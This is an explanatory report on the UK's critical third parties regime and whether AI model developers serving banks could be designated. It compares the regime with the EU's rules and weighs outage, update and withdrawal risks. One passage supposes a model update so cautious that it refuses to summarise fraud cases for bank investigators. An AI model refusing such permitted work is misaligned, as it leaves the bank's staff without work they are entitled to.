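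Most of the rules apply only to a provider's systemic services to banks. A cloud company's work for retailers is outside the regime entirely. The regulators can look at a less important service to banks if it shares technology with a systemic one. They can also ask about a service that could become systemic because firms are adopting it quickly.

Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers, checking them and planning for their failure. The Treasury said in its letter to the parliamentary committee that designation "does not diminish the responsibilities of regulated firms". A bank with no exit plan for its cloud provider would still be breaking the rules on outsourcing and operational resilience, even if the Bank of England oversees that provider.

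### Paying for oversight and finding the next candidates

The regulators normally pay for their work by charging the firms they regulate. On 24 November 2026 they asked for views on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties. They asked about the principles for charging, the measure on which to base a fee, the fee model and how to calculate each fee. Responses are due by 19 January 2027.

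The regulators also asked designated providers, and others that think they are likely to be designated, for data on their income from systemic services. The regulators could then charge higher fees to providers that earn more from these services. If providers pay fees, they may pass some of the cost on to banks through higher prices.

To find future candidates for designation, the regulators need to know which firms use which suppliers. So far they have relied partly on occasional requests for data. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require firms to report operational incidents and their arrangements with third parties more consistently. HSF Kramer notes that this information will help the regulators decide which suppliers to recommend.

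The new reports should also show where incidents begin. More than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents*, a briefing on the new rules. The figure does not show how many of these incidents came from the same few suppliers, which the regulators need to know to measure concentration.

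### The European Union's version

The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 technology providers as critical. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

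The EU authorities chose which providers to designate using registers of suppliers that financial firms already kept. The UK made its first designations before its fuller reporting system was in place. EU supervisors make the designations, while in the UK the regulators recommend providers and the Treasury decides whether to designate them.

The EU's list is longer, but it covers many more countries and uses different criteria, so its length does not show that EU oversight is stricter. Several companies are on both lists and could face two sets of questions about the same systems. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the UK and EU authorities signed a memorandum on cooperation. The UK regulators will also accept an incident report that a provider wrote for another authority if it contains everything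 their rules require.

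## Could an AI model developer be designated?

Yes, the Treasury can designate any company, including an AI model developer, if the loss of the services it provides to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, confirmed this in the Bank's letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 1 April 2026. She wrote that a company "could be designated as a CTP" (critical third party) if the failure of its AI services would endanger financial stability.

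A developer could be designated without being large or famous. In November the Treasury designated Form3, a payments specialist that few bank customers have heard of. A small developer whose model checks payments at many banks could meet the test before a famous one whose chatbot the banks use to draft emails.

### One developer, two uses

Suppose eight of the ten largest UK banks buy a language model from the same developer. In one case their staff use it to draft documents and write code. In the other, the banks use it to review payments that their older software has flagged as suspicious, and the money doesn't move until the model has answered. The factors that the Treasury and the regulators consider then give different results:

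| Factor | Drafting and coding | Checking payments |
|---|---|---|
| Importance to essential activities | Low: work slows, but customers can still pay and borrow | High: flagged payments wait until somebody clears them |
| Number and type of firms | Eight large banks | The same eight large banks |
| Speed and spread of harm | Days or weeks, mostly inside each bank | Hours, reaching people and companies that are waiting for money |
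| Ease of replacement | Staff can work without it or try another model | Each bank must test and approve another model first |
| Access to data and assets | Internal documents and code | Payment data, and perhaps the power to block a payment |

The number of banks is the same in both cases, so popularity alone can't determine whether a developer should be designated. Suppose each of the eight banks handles five million payments a day and flags 1% of them, or 50,000. If staff at each bank can review 5,000 a day by hand, an outage would leave 45,000 payments a day stuck at each bank, or 360,000 in total. The banks could release them unchecked, but that would let some fraud through. The Treasury could reasonably conclude that such a failure might damage confidence in the financial system.

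It might conclude otherwise if every bank kept its previous fraud software ready to take over, because a supplier is less critical when its customers are well prepared to lose it.

The failure of a customer service chatbot could be minor or serious. If the chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, customers can manage without it for a day. But if banks have cut their call centres because it handles most enquiries, an outage may leave customers at all eight banks unable to report stolen cards that day.

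Coding isn't always a minor use of AI. The FPC has considered a future in which banks rely on a few AI companies to find and repair security flaws. If a bank lost access to its model while attackers were exploiting a new flaw, the loss could matter within hours.

Banks have a reason to be slow to give AI models control of payments, because AI systems are probabilistic and their outputs can vary, while payment systems usually need predictable results. The Bank of England's July 2026 report cites work by the International Monetary Fund on this conflict.

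### What the cloud designations may already cover

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, and the Treasury has designated a company in each group. Google also develops one of the leading families of models, so the regime already applies to part of a group that develops frontier AI.

It is not public whether these model services count as systemic services. The Treasury tells each provider which of its services it considers systemic, but its July announcement does not list them. In November it gave only the example of "certain technology platforms", Wraight reported. The Treasury also does not publish its reasons for choosing each provider, according to Thomas in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

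If a model service is systemic, the cloud company must test it, set a limit on disruption and control changes to it. If only the underlying computing service is systemic, the rules cover a failure of the computers that run the model but may not cover a bad update to the model.

Tom Mutton of the Bank of England argued in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that one "cannot really unbundle the AI model from the cloud provision", and that models, cloud computing and data tend to come as a package. When an MP asked whether the regime was only for cloud companies, Mutton replied that it would apply to any critical third party. His description of a package fits a bank that buys everything from one cloud company, but it doesn't determine which services are covered, because the Treasury can treat one part of a package as systemic and leave out another.

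A cloud designation could also affect an outside developer indirectly. Under the rules, companies in a designated provider's supply chain that are essential to a systemic service are "Key Nth Party providers". If Amazon's model service were systemic and depended on another developer's model, Amazon would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the developer cooperated and gave the regulators relevant information. The developer itself would not have to follow the full set of rules.

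A bank that buys directly from the developer gets less protection. If the developer rents its computers from a designated cloud company, the regime may make those computers more reliable, but it doesn't require the developer to test its updates.

### What MPs, the authorities and the industry want

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that examines the work of the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. It accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public and the financial system to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. The committee recommended that the Treasury designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026. If the Treasury moved too slowly, the committee wanted the FPC to use its power to make formal recommendations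 to it.

The Treasury did not commit to that deadline. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported in April that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". Hillier said the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". Lucy Rigby, then the responsible Treasury minister, expected to make the first decisions in 2026 but would not name the companies under consideration, to protect the integrity of the process. She also told the MPs that the Treasury was gathering evidence on "a number of potential designations".

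The first four designations came in July. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) notes that they followed the MPs' report. The MPs may have sped up the decision, but Treasury officials were already collecting evidence in December 2025, before the report came out.

Whether the Treasury has done what the MPs asked depends on what they meant by major AI providers. Bobby Dean, a member of the committee, said in October 2025 that 90% of UK banks relied on AI from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but he didn't give a source. If the MPs meant these companies, the Treasury has designated part of each, though perhaps not for their AI services. If they also meant OpenAI and Anthropic, the Treasury had not designated either by 17 November.

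The Treasury decides case by case which providers to designate. It calls the regime "rolling", meaning it can add providers over time, but it wants to include only the most critical ones and expects the total to stay small.

The Bank denied that it was waiting to see what happened. Breeden pointed to its monitoring of AI use, its discussions with firms and its plans to include AI in tests of the financial sector, and wrote that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". She added that a joint taskforce of the authorities and the industry had now published the shared responsibility model.

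The Bank also expects important suppliers below the threshold for designation to be resilient. The regime gives it no direct power over them, so it has to work through the banks it supervises. That may not achieve much if the supplier is a large AI developer and the bank is one of its smaller customers.

Banks had told the MPs that they were used to managing their dependence on outside suppliers, according to Dean. Their trade association, UK Finance (2026), listed frontier AI providers, telecoms firms and energy companies among the shared dependencies that could disrupt several firms. The government's two AI Champions, who work for Starling Bank and Lloyds, want a wider range of suppliers and "appropriate scrutiny" of the critical ones, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026).

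The designated cloud companies were cooperative in public. Amazon Web Services said it would comply with all applicable regulations, and Google Cloud said the regime could make UK finance more resilient if the authorities implemented it well and worked with the industry. Both companies already knew the Treasury was designating them, so their statements are weak evidence of what a company that mainly develops models would say. The July announcement includes no statement from OpenAI or Anthropic.

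### What designation could prevent

Designation would help most with an outage, because the developer would have to test and rehearse its response and keep banks informed. Banks would still need a backup. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, told the Treasury Committee about a stress test that assumes a service has failed and examines what each firm would use instead. The backup must be ready and able to handle the workload, which rules out pen and paper for a large bank.

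A harmful update is harder to prevent. The regime's change management rule should catch an update that makes the model crash or reject ordinary requests. But the developer doesn't know every bank's instructions and data, so an update could pass all its tests and still be useless for some of a bank's work. For example, a new version that is better at refusing to help criminals might also refuse to summarise fraud cases for a bank's investigators.

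Mutton told the MPs that understanding when a model has changed is both key and one of the most difficult parts. Designation could help regulators press for earlier warning of changes. Each bank would still have to test the new version on its own work, and would need enough time to do so before the developer switched off the old one.

Designation does less to address an error shared by many users, because the regime mainly aims to keep services running. If six banks used a model that underestimated the risk of lending to small builders, the developer could stay within every disruption limit while the banks made bad loans.

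Hall compared this kind of problem with the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had packaged American mortgages together on the assumption that borrowers in different places would not all get into trouble at once. When they did, the investors who lost most were those who had not realised how much depended on that assumption. Supervisors who examine banks' lending are more likely to find such an error than those who check whether a model stays online. Powers over a designated developer could then help supervisors get information about the model, but the banks would still have to deal with the loans.

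The remaining failure is that a foreign government orders a model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode.

There is no documented disruption to UK finance from this order. The Treasury's announcement of 10 July and UK Finance's commentary of 16 July discuss dependence on technology suppliers but don't mention the withdrawal. But if banks had needed one of the two models to clear payments, they would have been without it for 19 days.

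A UK designation would not cancel a US order. The Bank of England could direct the developer to restore the service, but the developer might have to break US law to obey. Banning the developer from serving UK banks would make the shortage worse. The regulators could achieve more beforehand, for example by asking the developer to test a sudden withdrawal and to plan how customers could move to an older model. The regime's rule on ending services is less useful, because an orderly handover takes time, which a government order may not allow.

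Dean had raised this kind of risk eight months earlier, asking whether reliance on American companies exposed the UK to a US president willing to use economic power. Mutton replied that a supplier's importance mattered, not its location. That is a good basis for deciding which suppliers to designate, but location affects how much designation can achieve, since UK regulators have less influence over a company when its own government has ordered it to stop.

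The European Union has the same problem. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) reports that all but one of the leading AI providers used by the EU's financial sector have their headquarters outside the EU. Keeping a second American model in reserve protects a bank against an outage, but less against US policy. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. An open-weight model is harder to take away, because the bank can keep a copy on its own computers.

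### Critical now, or only later?

The main disagreement is about timing. The MPs wanted the major AI providers designated by the end of 2026, while the authorities have seen AI dependence mostly as a risk that could grow. Hall told the MPs in October 2025 that the AI already adopted posed no systemic risk, so the FPC had not recommended new powers. That month the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, found that financial firms appeared to make only limited use of generative AI for critical functions.

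Both judgements are now more than a year old, and firms have adopted more AI since, though in November 2026 the FPC still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. In the regulators' latest survey, 46% of respondents had deployed agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, Business Quarter reported. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures count firms regardless of what their agents do, so a firm whose agent books meeting rooms counts the same as one whose agent moves money. They show that banks are handing over more work, but not that losing one developer would stop payments.

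The MPs' argument about how long the process takes is stronger. If the regulators recommended a developer in January 2027, it would probably not have to submit a map of its systems and an incident playbook until the middle of 2028. Banks could come to depend on a new model much faster than that. The FCA-commissioned Mills Review predicts that financial services will become "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated" by 2030, according to the law firm CMS.

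The law limits how early the Treasury can act, however. It can't designate a developer merely because banks might depend on it in 2028.

To judge whether a particular developer could be designated, the regulators would need to know which firms use its models, for which services, and how long those firms could manage without them. Firms' new reports on their suppliers should provide some of this information from March 2027. The regulators may still have to ask further questions where a bank uses a model built into another company's software, because the bank's contract is with that company.
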